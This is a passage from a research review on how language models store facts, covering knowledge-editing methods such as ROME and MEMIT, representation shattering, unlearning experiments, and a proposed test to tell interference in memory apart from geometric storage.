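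The tests covered three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit (2025). The rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. In one cluster of 1,149 facts in GPT-J, 87.9% of the strong similarities were between facts about different subjects.

This fits interference in a crowded memory better than a tidy map of related entities. But the correlations may be higher than for randomly chosen facts, because the researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of effects. The similarities may also partly reflect wording, because in a prompt such as "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", the words for the relation come before the name and can also influence the vector.

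### Editing a ring

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, edited facts in a two-layer transformer that had formed a visible geometry, with its internal vectors arranged in rings. They placed 2,048 entities in three circular orders, each shuffled at random. For each order, the network had to learn which entity was one, two, three or four steps away in either direction, giving 24 relations. After training on random walks through these relations, it recalled 94 to 99% of the facts and answered questions that combined two relations almost as well.

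A ROME edit then moved one entity's answer by one to four places along the order. Accuracy on facts from an order that ROME was meant to protect fell by 1.9 points after a one-step edit, 66.7 after a two-step edit and 75.5 after a three-step edit. Larger edits also changed the distances between the vectors much more, and plots showed the rings breaking up, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Networks with more distorted vectors lost more accuracy (R² of 0.905).

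Nishi and colleagues also used MEMIT to edit the order of the months in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The edits made the model's answers one to three months too early in statements about which month comes eight to ten months after another. The further the answers were from the correct month, the more the model's ring of months broke up and the worse it did on a general reasoning test.

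The dependence on distance is evidence that the network stores the facts geometrically. In a table with random output vectors, all wrong answers are about equally far from the right one, so a three-step edit should do no more damage than a one-step edit. If the vectors lie on a ring, adjacent entities have similar vectors, so a one-step edit needs a smaller change than a three-step edit.

However, the pattern of damage also suggests interference. A three-step edit lowered recall by 77.1 points in the edited order and by 75.5 and 76.1 points in the other two, although the orders were unrelated. If the damage spread only through the edited ring, the other two should have lost less recall. Geometry may determine how large a change the edit requires, while overlapping keys spread that change to everything else in the layer, which would explain both results.

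The experiment is weak evidence about isolated facts because its facts are related. The answer two steps away follows from two one-step facts, and these relations strongly favour learning the order.

### Deleting a single fact

Unlearning means making a model forget something, such as private information. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares the weight updates used to unlearn different facts. The update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France was 84% similar to the update for unlearning that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so unlearning the first fact also partly unlearns the second. The comparison doesn't measure how often the model got Madrid wrong afterwards.

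The study attributes the overlap to general activity that many facts share. The two capitals may therefore be linked because the network uses the same components, such as the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, to answer questions about capitals, and not because of how it stores either fact.

A fact can also survive unlearning because the model can infer it from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, built a graph of the related facts that each model had learned, then unlearned selected supporting facts along with the target. This removed the target much more thoroughly than unlearning it alone, with little loss of general ability.

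Recovering a deleted fact in this way shows that the fact wasn't atomic relative to everything else the model knew. By contrast, nothing else in the invented biographies would reveal a deleted birth date. Recovery isn't evidence of geometric memory, because a network could also combine entries from a lookup table.

How a fact's links affect unlearning also depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) covers four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often if they were more entangled with the models' other knowledge (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). One method, which raises the error on the unwanted facts while holding other outputs steady, reversed this relationship (−0.14 to −0.25). Another, WHP, weakened it but left it positive (0.16 to 0.33).

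### Separating interference from geometry

Editing one fact can damage others whether the network stores facts in a crowded lookup table or in a geometry. Both accounts also predict more damage to facts with similar keys, because similar keys interfere in a crowded table and related entities have similar vectors in a geometry. A better way to distinguish them is to test whether damage depends on the number of steps between the edited entity and the others when the links are arbitrary.

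Suppose a single matrix reads the embeddings of the six-node ring, and someone edits the answer for node A. If the embeddings lie on a circle, ROME's formula gives the following leak into the answers for the other nodes. The last column gives the typical dot product of random 512-dimensional embeddings for comparison.

| Steps from A | Embeddings on a circle | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about ±0.04 |
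| 2 | −0.5 | about ±0.04 |
| 3 | −1 | about ±0.04 |

On the circle, the damage is predictable from the ring and is worst at the opposite node. With random embeddings, it is small and unrelated to distance. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same graph, one with frozen embeddings and one with learned ones, and making the same edits in both. Nishi and colleagues averaged the damage over each order, so their averages don't show whether it differed between entities near the edited one and distant ones.

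A version of the test for isolated facts could use the invented biographies. A researcher would change one person's stored birth date, then check the birth dates of that person's co-workers and of people who share none of the person's attributes. If the keys are unrelated to the facts, both groups' dates should change equally. If people with the same employer have similar embeddings, as in the arrangement Ravfogel and colleagues propose, the co-workers' dates should change more.
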